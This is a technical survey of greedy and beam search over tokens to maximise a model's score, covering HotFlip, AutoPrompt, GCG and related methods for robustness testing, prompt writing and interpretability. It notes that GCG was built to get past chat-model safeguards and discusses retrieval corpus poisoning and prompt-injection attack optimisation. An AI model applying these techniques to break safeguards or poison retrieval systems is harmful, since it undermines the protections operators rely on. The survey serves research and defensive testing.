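# Greedy and beam search for token sequences that maximise a learned score: methods, cost and limits

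## What is searched, what is scored, and the basic terms

Greedy search and beam search find text that a trained model scores highly. The model may be a classifier that rates film reviews from negative to positive, a language model that assigns a probability to an answer, or a model that measures how well a caption fits a photograph. The search starts from some text, often meaningless, replaces a word or part of a word, runs the model on the result and keeps the replacements that raise the score. Researchers use these methods to test classifiers for weaknesses, write prompts, recover a usable prompt from a picture and find out what the parts of a model respond to. The search is hard because there are too many possible texts to try them all, and because a word can't be changed by a small amount, as the brightness of a pixel can.

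### Tokens, vectors and scores

Before a language model processes a text, software splits the text into tokens. A token is a word or part of a word from a fixed list called the vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of entries or more. For each token, the model stores an embedding, which is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The model first looks up the embeddings of the tokens in the text, and all its later computation uses them.

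A token can also be written as a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 at the token's place and 0 everywhere else. If the embeddings are the rows of a matrix E, multiplying the one-hot vector by E gives the same embedding as a lookup. But only the multiplication has a derivative, as Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) point out in *ADAPT*, and this derivative makes it possible to estimate how the score would change with a different token.

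The scorer is the trained model together with whatever its user wants to measure. It is a function F(x) of a sequence x = (x₁, …, xₙ) of n tokens. A forward pass is one run of the model from text to score. A backward pass goes through the same computation in reverse to calculate the gradient, which is the rate at which the score would change if each number in the input rose slightly. A forward pass requires access only to the model's output, whereas a backward pass requires access to its internal weights. Many papers minimise a loss instead, which is the score with its sign reversed.

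The problem is then to find

x* = argmax F(x), over all sequences x of n tokens from the vocabulary.

In most applications part of the text stays fixed. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) gives a general form in which the free tokens x sit between a fixed beginning p and a fixed ending s, either of which may be empty, and the same x must work for all N examples. With the sign reversed to match the notation here, the search maximises the sum of F(pᵢ + x + sᵢ) over i = 1, …, N, where + joins pieces of text. In *The Safety Operator* (2026), for instance, the fixed part is a written instruction and the search chooses only the tokens that follow it. The user may also limit the length of x or bar some of the vocabulary from it.

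### A million neighbours

The standard case here has 20 free positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The number of possible sequences is the vocabulary size raised to the number of free positions, which is 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of text generation, notes that enumerating them all would in principle find the best one. But a computer scoring a billion sequences a second since the Big Bang would have scored fewer than 10²⁷ of them.

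Only 999,980 texts differ from the current one by a single token, because each of the 20 positions has 49,999 alternatives. About 475 billion differ by two tokens. The searches therefore move locally, improving a text step by step. This approach relies on the assumption that texts which differ in one token tend to have related scores.

The texts within one allowed change of the current text form its neighbourhood. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) lists insertion, deletion, reordering and merging among the changes researchers have tried, but replacement is by far the most common. Replacement also keeps the text's length constant, which simplifies the bookkeeping.

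A local optimum is a text that none of its neighbours outscores, though better texts may exist further away. Suppose a sentiment classifier scores two-word texts that start with "not" or "very" and end with "good" or "bad". It gives "very good" 0.9, "not bad" 0.7, "not good" 0.1 and "very bad" 0.05. If neighbours differ by one word, "not bad" is a local optimum because both its neighbours, "not good" and "very bad", score lower. Reaching "very good" from "not bad" takes two swaps, and the first always lowers the score.

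Greedy search keeps one text at a time and moves to the best candidate it has checked. If it accepts only improvements, it never leaves "not bad". Beam search keeps several texts at each step, and their number is the beam width. With a width of two, it would keep both "not bad" and the runner-up, "not good", which is a single swap away from "very good". A wider beam makes the search more likely to get past "not bad" but doesn't guarantee it, because the text that leads to a better one may rank too low to be kept.

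Both names also describe ways of building a text from left to right. In greedy decoding, the usual example from text generation, the program picks the most likely next token and never revisits it. *Large Language Models* points out that the result is not, in general, the most likely sequence overall. A search that edits a complete text can change an early token, but it is not guaranteed to find the best text either.

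### Why ordinary gradient ascent fails

The standard way to raise a model's score on an image is to compute the gradient with respect to every pixel, move all the pixels a small step in the direction that increases the score, and repeat. Every intermediate result is still an image. The same procedure also raises the score when applied to token embeddings, but the vocabulary typically has only 50,000 points in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a small step from one of them lands between tokens. Getting a text back requires rounding each vector to a nearby token, which can erase the entire gain in score.

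If the steps are small, the text may not change at all. In *EmbedGrad*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adjusted the embeddings of a short instruction to reason step by step, which raised a small mathematics model's accuracy on a set of 500 problems from 14.74% to 58.96%. But the token that best matched each adjusted vector was always the original one. Converting the improved prompt back to text therefore gives the old prompt and its old accuracy, which doesn't help anyone who needs text. Hou and colleagues consider the match an advantage, because they feed the vectors straight into the model and want the prompt to keep its meaning.

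Unrestrained ascent has the opposite fault, because it can produce vectors far from any real word. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, ran it on embeddings to maximise the activation of neurons in a model trained on image captions. The resulting vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.24 to the closest real word, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. After rounding, the texts activated the neurons less than phrases from an ordinary corpus did.

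Even a vector close to a token may behave very differently from it, because each token is the nearest one for a whole region of the space. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained vectors to solve a classification task while a penalty held them near the embeddings of an unrelated text. They tried 62 such texts on five tasks. On a sentiment task, the vectors rounded almost exactly to the unrelated text and still gave 91.9% accuracy, compared with 92.4% without the penalty. The rounded text is therefore poor evidence of what the vectors do. Rounding after every step keeps the search on real tokens, but in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) warn that the vectors may then stop moving if the nearest tokens are far away and the step size is wrong.

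Continuous methods can still work. Poerner and colleagues beat the corpus phrases with a variant that optimises a mixture of tokens at each position and gradually sharpens the mixture until one token dominates. It is less clear how widely this approach works. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) reports that a similar attempt on BERT, a larger language model, had failed. Greedy and beam methods mostly use the gradient only to estimate which token swaps are worth trying, then run the scorer on the actual texts.

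### Four things to maximise

The simplest scorer is a sentiment classifier. Researchers usually search against one to test its robustness, by maximising the probability of the wrong label and seeing how little of the text has to change. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) swapped words in film reviews under strict conditions, including that the new word be close in meaning and the same part of speech. One or two swaps changed the label on only 41 reviews, 2% of those the classifier had got right. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) left the reviews unchanged and searched for the same three words to put in front of all of them, excluding words that themselves express sentiment. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 86.2% to 29.1%. The classifiers differ, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but much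 of the gap probably comes from what each search was allowed to change. Texts found this way are also useful as training data. When Ebrahimi and colleagues added them to the training data of a character-level news classifier, the success rate of their own search against it fell from 98.16% to 69.32%.

For prompt writing, F is the probability that a language model gives the right answer. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) placed each film review in a template, followed by a few free tokens shared by all reviews and a blank for the model to fill. The score was the total probability of a small set of words standing for the correct label. With the tokens the search found, the language model RoBERTa labelled 91.4% of test reviews correctly, against 85.2% with a handwritten prompt. For BERT the figures were 82.3% and 63.2%. The size of the gain is uncertain because the comparison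 used only one handwritten prompt. The search was partly meant to measure what the model had already learned, which a poorly written prompt would understate. Because the search does not change the model's weights, the accuracy it reaches is a lower bound on what the model had learned.

Other scorers measure similarity between vectors. CLIP is a model that turns both images and texts into vectors in one shared space, so a search can look for a text whose vector is close to that of a given picture. An image generator can then use the text as a prompt. Wen and colleagues searched for prompts of eight tokens in this way. On one collection of pictures, the images generated from these prompts had an average similarity of 0.697 to the originals, compared with 0.707 for a tool that writes prompts of about 77 tokens using a captioning model and a bank of stock phrases. Williams, Schwarzschild and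 colleagues (2024) explain in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* that the search uses CLIP instead of the generator because, with the usual settings of one greedy method, scoring the candidates on real output would mean producing at least 512 images per step.

The same kind of search can target search engines that compare queries and passages as vectors. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, reran an earlier team's code, which looks for a 50-token passage with the highest average similarity to a set of training queries. With the retrieval model Contriever, the finished passage appeared in the top 20 results for 80.1% of new queries from the same question set, but with a version of another model, DPR, it appeared for none. The search method was the same for both models, so its success depends heavily on the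 scorer.

The last scorer, F, is the activation of a neuron or other feature inside the model, and a text that maximises it is a clue to what the feature detects. The common alternative is to run the model over a large corpus and list the passages with the highest activations. One run covers thousands of features, but it can only find text that the corpus contains. Thompson and colleagues studied a neuron in the language model Pythia-12B that responds to "i.e." and to "for example". Their search found the combination "i.e. for example", which activates the neuron more strongly, and the misspelling "exmaple", which they would otherwise have had to scan a large dataset to find. Poerner and colleagues describe a neuron tied to the word "race" for which the top corpus phrase was misleading because it concerned only horses, while the optimised text also included motorcycles.

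### From HotFlip to shared toolkits

This line of work starts with HotFlip (2017), in which Ebrahimi and colleagues estimated the best single swap from one forward and one backward pass. In 2019 Wallace and colleagues searched for a few tokens that work in front of any text, instead of editing one text, and in 2020 AutoPrompt used their search to write prompts. Zou and colleagues published greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) in 2023 to get past the safeguards of chat models. GCG draws its candidates from all positions at once, and others have since applied it to image prompts and internal features. Ben-Tov and Sharif say that GCG came from subtle changes to AutoPrompt, and that small implementation changes like these have made a qualitative difference to results. Their 2026 toolkit offers 17 search methods and 16 losses through one interface. They built it partly because advances had spread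 slowly between fields. Researchers testing retrieval systems had largely stayed with weaker methods, although the optimisation problem was identical.

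## Estimating the effect of every token swap from one gradient

Scoring all 999,980 single-swap neighbours of a 20-token text takes one forward pass per neighbour. The HotFlip method of Ebrahimi and colleagues estimates all these scores with one forward and one backward pass. The estimates can be badly wrong, and how a search should use them depends on where the errors come from and how large they are.

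### One formula, a million estimates

Suppose token a stands at position i, and write e_a for its embedding. The backward pass gives g_i, the gradient of the score with respect to that embedding, with one entry for each number in it. If the embedding moves by a short vector d, the score changes by about d · g_i, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Replacing a with token b moves the embedding by e_b − e_a, which gives

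estimated gain = (e_b − e_a) · g_i.

This is a first-order approximation. It would be exact if the score changed at a constant rate from a to b.

The same formula follows from writing the lookup as a one-hot vector times the matrix E. The score then has a derivative for every token at every position, including the 49,999 tokens not at that position. By the chain rule, the derivative for token b at position i is e_b · g_i. Ebrahimi and colleagues write a swap from token a to token b as a vector with −1 in a's place and 1 in b's. The derivative in that direction is the entry for b minus the entry for a, which is again the estimated gain. The embedding and one-hot versions therefore rank the tokens at a position identically. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, credit the embedding version with better accuracy, but any difference in results must come from something else, such as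 how many candidates each method checks.

In the standard case, the result is a table of 20 × 50,000 entries. Each entry is one dot product, and a single matrix multiplication computes them all. Wallace and colleagues report that rating the whole vocabulary this way took less computation than a forward pass on every model they considered. To find tokens that work for many examples, they average the gradient over a batch and use the same formula.

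The term e_a · g_i is the same for every candidate at a position, so a search that only ranks tokens within each position can leave it out. A search that compares swaps at different positions must include it, because replacing a token that is already good improves the score less.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also extended the estimate to insertions and deletions in a classifier that reads single characters. An inserted character pushes every later character in the word one place right, so they treat the insertion as a series of swaps and add up the estimates. A long series could score well merely because it contains more swaps, so they divide the total by √(2N), the length of the vector that represents N swaps.

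Researchers also use the formula for tasks other than classification. Williams and colleagues use it to rank swaps in a prompt that should match a picture. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) applies it to a model's written reasoning, to make the text less useful for training a copy of the model. That method makes the swap with the highest estimate, then repeats to change more tokens.

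### When the best-rated swap is the worst

Always taking the top-rated swap can fail even in a tiny example. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, u and v, and the score is F(u,v) = 2u + v − u². The current token is at (0,0), where the score is 0 and the gradient is (2,1). There are three possible replacements.

| Token | Embedding | Estimated gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 4 | 0 |
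| B | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| C | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The estimate for A is 2×2 + 1×0 = 4, but the actual score at (2,0) is 4 − 4 = 0. A search that takes the top-rated token therefore picks the worst of the three and gains nothing. If it runs the scorer on the two top-rated tokens, it finds true gains of 0 for A and 1.5 for B, and picks the best of the three. AutoPrompt and GCG therefore use the estimate only to make a shortlist, and use exact scores to make the final choice. The next section discusses how long the shortlist should be.

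The error in each estimate is exactly u², the term whose slope is zero at the starting point. The error is 4 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. A is twice as far along u as B, so its error is four times as large.

### Where the errors come from

The same thing happens in real models. The true gain is the average slope along the straight line from e_a to e_b times the line's length, but the estimate uses only the slope at the start. If the slope changes steadily, the error grows with the square of the distance. There is little reason to expect steady change, however, because the points between two tokens do not correspond to any text and the model was never trained on them.

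Distance also distorts the ranking. The estimate grows in proportion to the distance between the old and new tokens' embeddings, without limit, while many scores, such as probabilities, have a fixed maximum. Tokens with faraway embeddings therefore tend to get extreme estimates, high or low. Choosing the highest of 50,000 estimates makes this worse, because the chosen token is likely to have a large positive error.

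Wu and colleagues tried to limit the error in the gradient estimate by staying close to the current token. They searched for tokens that a language model can't reliably repeat when asked to, usually because they were rare in its training data. Their score was the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. At each step they estimated the entropy for only the 32 tokens nearest to the current one, computed it exactly for the eight with the highest estimates, and moved to the token with the highest exact value. The search generally found fewer of the tokens they were looking for when they widened the neighbourhood, and far fewer when they removed the limit altogether. With the limit in place, the search still worked when they computed the exact entropy for only one candidate per step.

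They attribute the effect to the estimate losing accuracy with distance. It could also arise because such tokens often cluster together in the embedding space, as earlier researchers had found. Near neighbours of one would then be good candidates even if the estimate were useless. The search also visits a large part of the vocabulary over time, so it loses little by moving in short steps. A search for the best token at one position might lose more, since that token could be far away.

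Saturation causes errors in the opposite direction. A typical two-way classifier computes a raw number z and converts it to a probability p with a curve that flattens as p nears 0 or 1. The curve's slope is p(1 − p), which is about 0.001 at p = 0.999. A swap that lowers z by 10 would reduce p to 0.04, but the estimate predicts a fall of only 0.01, even if it gets the change in z exactly right. This alone does not change the ranking of swaps, because the flat curve shrinks all the estimates for a text by the same factor. The ranking becomes less accurate when units inside the model saturate by different amounts, or when the search adds up probabilities over many examples. In the second case, examples with probabilities near 0 or 1 contribute almost nothing to the gradient, even if a swap could change their labels.

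Changing several tokens at once introduces further errors. A single gradient estimates the effect of two swaps by adding their separate estimates, which ignores any effect one swap has on the other. The classifier in the previous section gave "not bad" 0.7 and "very good" 0.9. Changing only the first word of "not bad" gives "very bad" and lowers the score by 0.65. Changing only the second gives "not good" and lowers it by 0.6. Although these figures are exact, adding them predicts that changing both words will lower the score by 1.25, when it actually raises the score by 0.2.

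Ebrahimi and colleagues handled this in their main search by recomputing the gradient after each change and adding up the estimates. To produce training examples quickly, however, they applied all the top-rated changes at once after a single backward pass. They consider this search strictly weaker than the one with fresh gradients and a beam, and think it is the main reason their retrained classifier remained easy to fool.

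The gradient entirely omits one effect of a swap when the swapped token is part of the model's output. This arose in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, where Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) searched for a prompt and the model's continuation together. The gradient at an output token reflects how the token affects the probability of what follows, but not how probable the token itself is after what comes before. Nothing follows the last output token, so the gradient of the output's probability is zero there and can't be used to choose between tokens.

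The missing part can be computed exactly, because one forward pass gives the probability of every token in the vocabulary at that position. ARCA, a method by Jones and colleagues, adds this value to the estimate of the rest. It found French and German prompts that the model continued in English, whereas AutoPrompt found none.

### How well estimates track true gains

Cardoso and colleagues tested the estimate on 50 features inside Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They took saved runs of GCG and generated 64 new candidates from the 1,024 tokens ranked highest by the gradient, and another 64 from tokens to which the language model gave high probability at the position being swapped. They then recorded which swaps raised the feature's activation and where those swaps ranked by gradient.

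The improvements in the first set were spread almost evenly over the ranking, whereas an accurate estimate would have placed most of them near the top. The highest ranks did contribute a disproportionate share of the total gain, so rank was a poor guide to whether a swap would help but a better guide to where the rare large gains were. The even spread is weaker evidence against the estimate than it seems, because all the candidates in this set ranked in the top 0.4% of Gemma's vocabulary of roughly 256,000 tokens. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, they found more improvements among the higher-rated ones.

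The results were different for tokens that the language model proposed. Many of the improvements ranked at the top by gradient, but a second group, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, ranked at the very bottom. Cardoso and colleagues conclude that the estimate systematically undervalues some useful tokens. However, these are counts of successful swaps, not success rates, so if the language model proposed a lot of punctuation, that may explain some of the second group.

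In a larger comparison covering 486 features from six of the model's 26 layers, GCG did better than a gradient-free beam search in the early layers but slightly worse in the last ones. This is consistent with the estimate becoming less reliable as more layers separate the embeddings from the feature. The evidence is indirect, however, because the comparison measures the final activation rather than the accuracy of the estimates, and features in late layers may also be harder to activate for other reasons.

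An exact comparison takes much less computation for models of biological sequences. DNA has four letters, so a sequence of 1,000 letters has only 3,000 single-letter variants. Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi (2024), in *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments*, compared the estimated effect of every such change with the true one. Across architectures and training settings, the estimates matched the true effects about as closely as the true effects from different trained models match each other.

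The effects of mutations were harder to approximate efficiently for RNA. In *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture*, Valencia and Hendrix (2023) trained a model to recognise RNA that codes for proteins and estimated these effects with a version of integrated gradients. This technique averages the gradient over a series of points between a reference input and the actual one, so that a single flat or steep spot matters less. Their estimates correlated strongly with the true effects of mutations that leave the encoded protein the same.

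Agreement probably won't be as good for text as it is for DNA. A search over text chooses among 50,000 alternatives per position rather than three, so it has far more opportunity to pick a token merely because the error in its estimate is large.

### Averaging over tokens and over steps

ARCA also tries to improve the estimate by averaging gradients. It substitutes several random tokens into the position, computes the gradient for each, which can be done in one batch, and ranks the whole vocabulary by dot product with the average instead of with the gradient at the current token. Jones and colleagues suggest this might help because averaging reduces the noise of any single gradient, and because gradients taken at scattered points describe the score better far from the current token.

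The three-token example shows the second effect. The gradient of F at a point (u,v) is (2 − 2u, 1), so at A, B and C it is (−2,1), (0,1) and (2,1). The average is (0,1), which gives ratings of 0 for A, 0.5 for B and 1 for C. The order is still wrong, since C ranks above B, the best token. But A has dropped from first to last, so a shortlist of two now contains the two best tokens.

Jones and colleagues tested the method by searching for prompts that a language model would complete with the name of a given US senator. The output was fixed, so the correction for output tokens did not apply and the method differed from AutoPrompt mainly in its averaging. The average success rate on GPT-2 was 72% for ARCA and 58% for AutoPrompt, and on the larger GPT-J it was 58% and 50%. The gap widened when prompts could contain only lowercase tokens, to 55% against 30% on GPT-2 and 41% against 26% on GPT-J.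 Some of ARCA's advantage may come from extra computation, because it computes several gradients at each step and AutoPrompt computes one.

*GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) extends the idea to search engines that compare texts as vectors. Its method changes several tokens for each gradient it computes, which saves backward passes but makes errors more harmful. It therefore averages gradients over texts with random replacements at many positions rather than just one. It then visits a random set of positions in turn and makes the best swap it finds at each, taking the earlier swaps into account without recomputing the gradient.

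Momentum instead averages gradients across steps. At each step the search adds the previous step's gradient, multiplied by a fixed weight, to the current one before ranking the tokens. MAC uses momentum to speed up GCG, and *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024) uses it where one text has to work in many contexts. In that setting the gradient varies with the batch of examples, and combining steps should smooth out some of that variation.

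Adding the older gradient can misrank swaps because it was computed for a different text. Suppose the search in the example has moved to B, where the gradient is (0,1), which correctly ranks C above A as the next move. Adding half of the previous gradient, (2,1), gives (1,1.5), which ranks A above C. The problem is probably milder in a 20-token text, because a single swap leaves the other 19 tokens unchanged.

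### Predicting the gradient

The backward pass takes time, so Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, replace it with a prediction of the gradient. They record the model's internal state at an intermediate layer and the true gradient for a set of training texts, then fit a linear formula that predicts the gradient from the internal state. Applying the formula to a new text requires only a forward pass, and often only part of one.

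The first experiment used predicted gradients to change embeddings directly, without converting them back to tokens. With a single step on Qwen3-4B, this raised successes per second from 0.65 to 4.11 but lowered the share of attempts that succeeded from 12.6% to 6.8%. The success rate fell further in longer searches, probably because the prediction errors build up. After ten steps on Qwen2.5-3B, searches using true gradients succeeded in 72.1% of cases, compared with 18.7% for those using predicted gradients.

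Token search tolerated the errors much better. Ciosek and colleagues used the predicted gradient in GCG but kept the exact checks, so a bad prediction could only worsen the shortlist. The search ran roughly 1.5 to 3 times as fast as ordinary GCG. On the larger of their two benchmarks, its success rate was 50.9% on Qwen2.5-3B (49.4% for ordinary GCG), 19.4% on Llama-2-7B (17.2%) and 4.4% on Qwen3-4B (5.0%). These differences are all within the margin of error.

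The experiment does not show that the predicted gradients are nearly as good as the real ones, because its random baseline inserts one random text without any search. A fairer control would draw candidates at random and then check their exact scores, as GCG does. Random shortlists can sometimes match gradient-based ones at equal computation, so these exact checks may account for much of the success.

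Direct measurements show that predicted gradients match true gradients only loosely. For one-step changes on Qwen2.5-3B, their cosine similarity was between 0.33 and 0.43, and their entries had the same sign 59% to 65% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A closer match did not always mean more successes. On one benchmark, a predictor with a similarity of 0.39 succeeded in 12.6% of cases, another with 0.33 succeeded in 20.7%, and the true gradient succeeded in 6.1%. Even the true gradient describes only very small changes reliably, which helps explain this result.

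Fitting a predictor for these one-step changes took between 159 and 260 seconds, and the predictor had to process 1,280 to 2,113 examples before it saved any time overall. Changing the model, scorer or type of text may require a new predictor. Ciosek and colleagues collected the training data for the token search by first running ordinary GCG on 80 prompts, so the method is of little use to someone who needs only a few texts.

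## Cutting the candidates down to a list that can be checked

One backward pass estimates the gain from each of the 999,980 swaps in the standard case, but finding a swap's true gain requires an exact check, which takes a forward pass. At every step, the search therefore has to pick a few hundred swaps to check. GCG first narrows the swaps by gradient, then picks at random from those left. Many searches also filter out texts that nobody could type or that change the meaning, and some use a small model to avoid most of the checks on a large one.

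### From a million swaps to 512

In the usual settings, which Ben-Tov and Sharif used to compare their version of GCG with another popular implementation, the numbers fall as follows.

| Stage | Swaps left | Share of all swaps |
|---|---|---|
| All single swaps | 999,980 | 100% |
| 256 highest estimates at each of 20 positions | 5,120 | 0.5% |
| Random sample | 512 | 0.05% |
| Best score after exact checks | 1 | 0.0001% |

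The algorithm listing in *Talking Nonsense* (2024) has the same steps with a sample of 256. To make each candidate, the program copies the current text, picks a position and replaces its token with one drawn uniformly at random from that position's shortlist of 256 tokens. The estimates therefore don't affect which token on the shortlist is drawn.

The first cut drops any good swap whose value the gradient underestimates. The search recomputes the gradient after every change, so a token that misses the shortlist now may make it later. But a token that the gradient always underestimates, as seems to happen with some punctuation, may never get an exact check. Every position also gets the same quota of 256 candidates, however many good swaps it has.

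The second cut discards about 90% of the shortlist at random. If the 512 draws are independent, the sample has a 9.5% chance of containing the best swap on the shortlist, a 63% chance of containing at least one of the best ten, and a more than 99% chance of containing at least one of the best 51, which make up the top 1%. A search that takes hundreds of steps can usually succeed with a very good swap at each step instead of the best one.

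### Why not check the 512 highest estimates?

Checking the 512 highest estimates would take as many forward passes as checking a random sample of 512, but the estimates at a position grow in proportion to the length of its gradient vector. A position with a much longer gradient than the others could therefore supply most of the 512, leaving few or no checks for the rest of the text. The quota and the random draw spread the checks over all 20 positions, about 26 to each.

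The highest estimates are also the most likely to be inflated by error. A random draw from the shortlist probably finds nearly as many improvements as picking the highest estimates, since Cardoso and colleagues found improvements at all ranks, but it will often miss the rare large gains near the top.

Sampling also keeps the search from repeating itself. If the search always checked the 512 highest-rated swaps and kept the current text when none improved it, the next step would compute the same gradient, check the same 512 swaps and fail again. With random draws, each failed step checks a different part of the shortlist, and 30 failed steps cover about 95% of it.

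AutoPrompt, by Shin and colleagues, doesn't use this kind of sampling and instead checks every token on the shortlist for one position. Its search is less likely to repeat itself because it scores prompts on batches of training examples. It computes the gradient on one batch and checks the candidates on another, so a token can't be chosen merely because it suits the examples that put it on the shortlist. The check is exact only for the second batch, so the search compares its prompts on held-out data before returning the best one.

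### How many candidates to check

Wallace and colleagues used a sentiment classifier to test the effect of shortlist size. They searched for five words to put in front of positive reviews, kept a single text at each step, and varied how many of the top-rated tokens they checked at each position. They report that checking several candidates greatly improved the results. This fits the earlier three-token example, where the top-rated swap gained nothing.

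In their main experiments, they checked 20 candidates per position for sentiment, 40 for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 100 for the language model GPT-2. They kept these numbers small because their hardware was limited, and they expected larger numbers to work better.

AutoPrompt provides weaker evidence. Shin and colleagues tried 10 and 100 candidates for sentiment, and 10 and 50 for the task with sentence pairs. They plotted accuracy against the number of free tokens and the number of words standing for each label, using 100 candidates, and saw similar trends with 10. The other settings therefore had much the same effect with 10 candidates as with 100, but accuracy itself may have differed, although Shin and colleagues used 10 in their later experiments with small training sets.

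A longer list cannot worsen the result of a single step, since it adds options without removing any, but it makes the step slower. With 128 checks per step instead of 512, a search can take almost four times as many steps with the same computation. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 methods under a fixed limit on computation. PAL, a variant of GCG that checks 128 candidates per step, did significantly better than GCG with 512 at making a language model produce a given response. PAL also ranked higher on a retrieval task, with an average rank of 2.31 against 3.14, but this difference was within the margin of error.

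PAL also differs from GCG in other ways, so the smaller sample may not be the reason. Still, the comparison shows that 512 is not a special number. RAL, a version of PAL, replaces the gradient with random numbers, so each position's shortlist is random, and it checks only 32 candidates per step. On the language-model task it roughly matched GCG. HotFlip, which makes the top-rated swap without any exact check, came last. At equal computation, exact checks therefore seem to matter more than the quality of the shortlist.

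The right number of candidates to check also depends on how many texts the user needs. Cardoso and colleagues wanted a separate text for each of hundreds of features, so every run had to be quick. They checked 32 candidates for each text they were improving, and a run took about 80 seconds on one graphics processor.

### Texts that nobody can type

A search works on tokens, but people and most software give a model text, and converting that text back to tokens does not always restore the sequence the search found. Suppose a vocabulary contains "sun", "flower" and "sunflower". If the search puts "flower" directly after "sun", it scores the two tokens. Anyone who types the result enters "sunflower", which the tokenizer converts to a single token with a different embedding, so the measured score is for a sequence that typing can't produce.

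The same problem affects watermarking, which hides a pattern in a model's choice of tokens so that software can later recognise the text. *Look It Up* (2026) traces the problem to the rules that merge characters into tokens, because these rules can split the same string differently when the surrounding text changes. The mismatch is rare in ordinary writing. *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) converted model-generated text to characters and back, and found that 99.5% of the tokens matched on average.

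Even at that rate, about one 20-token text in ten would contain a mismatch if the errors were independent. Mismatches are probably more common in optimised texts, because the search joins word fragments that rarely appear next to each other in ordinary writing.

The usual remedy is a round-trip check, in which the program converts each candidate to text, tokenises it again and discards the candidate if the tokens differ. The program should do this with the fixed text attached, because the first or last free token may merge with its neighbour. Comparing only the number of tokens, as *Look It Up* does, is not enough for a search, because two different sequences can have the same length.

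If the starting text passes and the search accepts only candidates that pass, every text along the way can be typed. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) proves the corresponding result for text written from left to right, that the finished text has no mismatch if no added token breaks the match.

The check is fast, taking about 0.7 milliseconds per generated token in *Look It Up*. At that speed, 512 candidates would take a little over a third of a second, compared with roughly nine seconds for a whole GCG step on a model with seven billion parameters. Losing candidates is a bigger drawback, since each text that fails leaves one fewer to score unless the program draws a replacement.

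Wallace and colleagues split the text into tokens again after each swap and continued from the new tokens, instead of discarding the candidate. They found that the problem rarely affected the search because their texts had only three to six tokens. Re-splitting can change the number of tokens, so it is less convenient when the number of positions is fixed.

Before ranking the vocabulary, the search can bar tokens that are unsuitable in any text, so that each position still gets 256 usable candidates. Ben-Tov and Sharif bar special tokens, which developers reserve for purposes such as marking where a user's message begins. They also bar tokens with characters outside ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation. Some of these tokens contain only a fragment of a character and can't be turned into text on their own, though many non-ASCII characters are easy to type on the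 right keyboard.

Banning tokens can also stop the search from raising the score by writing common answers into the prompt. When Shin and colleagues searched for prompts that make a model complete facts, such as the instrument a musician plays, they banned proper nouns and every token that was a correct answer in the training data.

Banning ordinary tokens can make the search less successful, as it did when Jones and colleagues allowed ARCA only lowercase tokens. The round-trip check is unnecessary for some purposes. Someone studying a neuron can feed tokens straight into the model, and the neuron's response is real even if no typed text would produce those tokens.

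### Keeping the meaning

A robustness test is only informative if the changed text should still get the original label. If a search turns "a good film" into "a bad film", the classifier is right to change its answer. When Ebrahimi and colleagues applied HotFlip to whole words, they therefore allowed a swap only under strict rules:

- The embeddings of the old and new words had to have a cosine similarity above 0.8.
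- Both words had to be the same part of speech.
- The old word could not be a stop word, meaning a very common word such as "the" or "of", because replacing one often makes the sentence ungrammatical.
- The new word could not be another form of the old one.

Under these rules, the search changed only 41 labels. In one case, it replaced "nice" with "wonderful" in a scathing review, which made the classifier rate the review as positive. The replacement hardly changed the review's meaning, so the positive rating is an error.

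The rules probably left few or no permitted replacements for many words, and a search with so little choice would often fail even against a weak classifier. The low figure therefore does not show that the classifier was robust. The similarity rule can also permit words with opposite meanings, because such words often appear in the same contexts and can have similar embeddings.

Ebrahimi and colleagues needed only a light filter for their news classifier, which reads text one character at a time. They allowed a change only if it produced a string that was not a known word, since readers can usually work out the original word from a misspelling but not from a different word. The search changed the label of more than 90% of articles, even when they required the classifier to be at least 90% confident in its wrong answer. People's median accuracy at labelling the articles fell only slightly,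 from 87.49% to 85.71%.

A program should apply any strict rules about which replacements are allowed before it ranks candidates by gradient. Few of a word's close synonyms are likely to be among the 256 highest-ranked tokens out of 50,000, so a program that filters after ranking may have no candidates left. If the rules allow only a handful of replacements per word, the program can check all of them exactly and doesn't need the gradient.

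### Taking candidates from a language model

A search that should produce readable text can take its candidates from a language model's likely next tokens rather than from the gradient. One forward pass over the current text gives the probability of every vocabulary token at each position, given the tokens before that position. The program picks a position, draws replacements according to these probabilities and computes the exact score for each. If the scorer is a language model, the pass that scores a text also supplies the candidates for the next step. For other scorers, the search needs a separate language model. One method in Ben-Tov and Sharif's toolkit draws from the ten most likely next tokens of a small version of Gemma.

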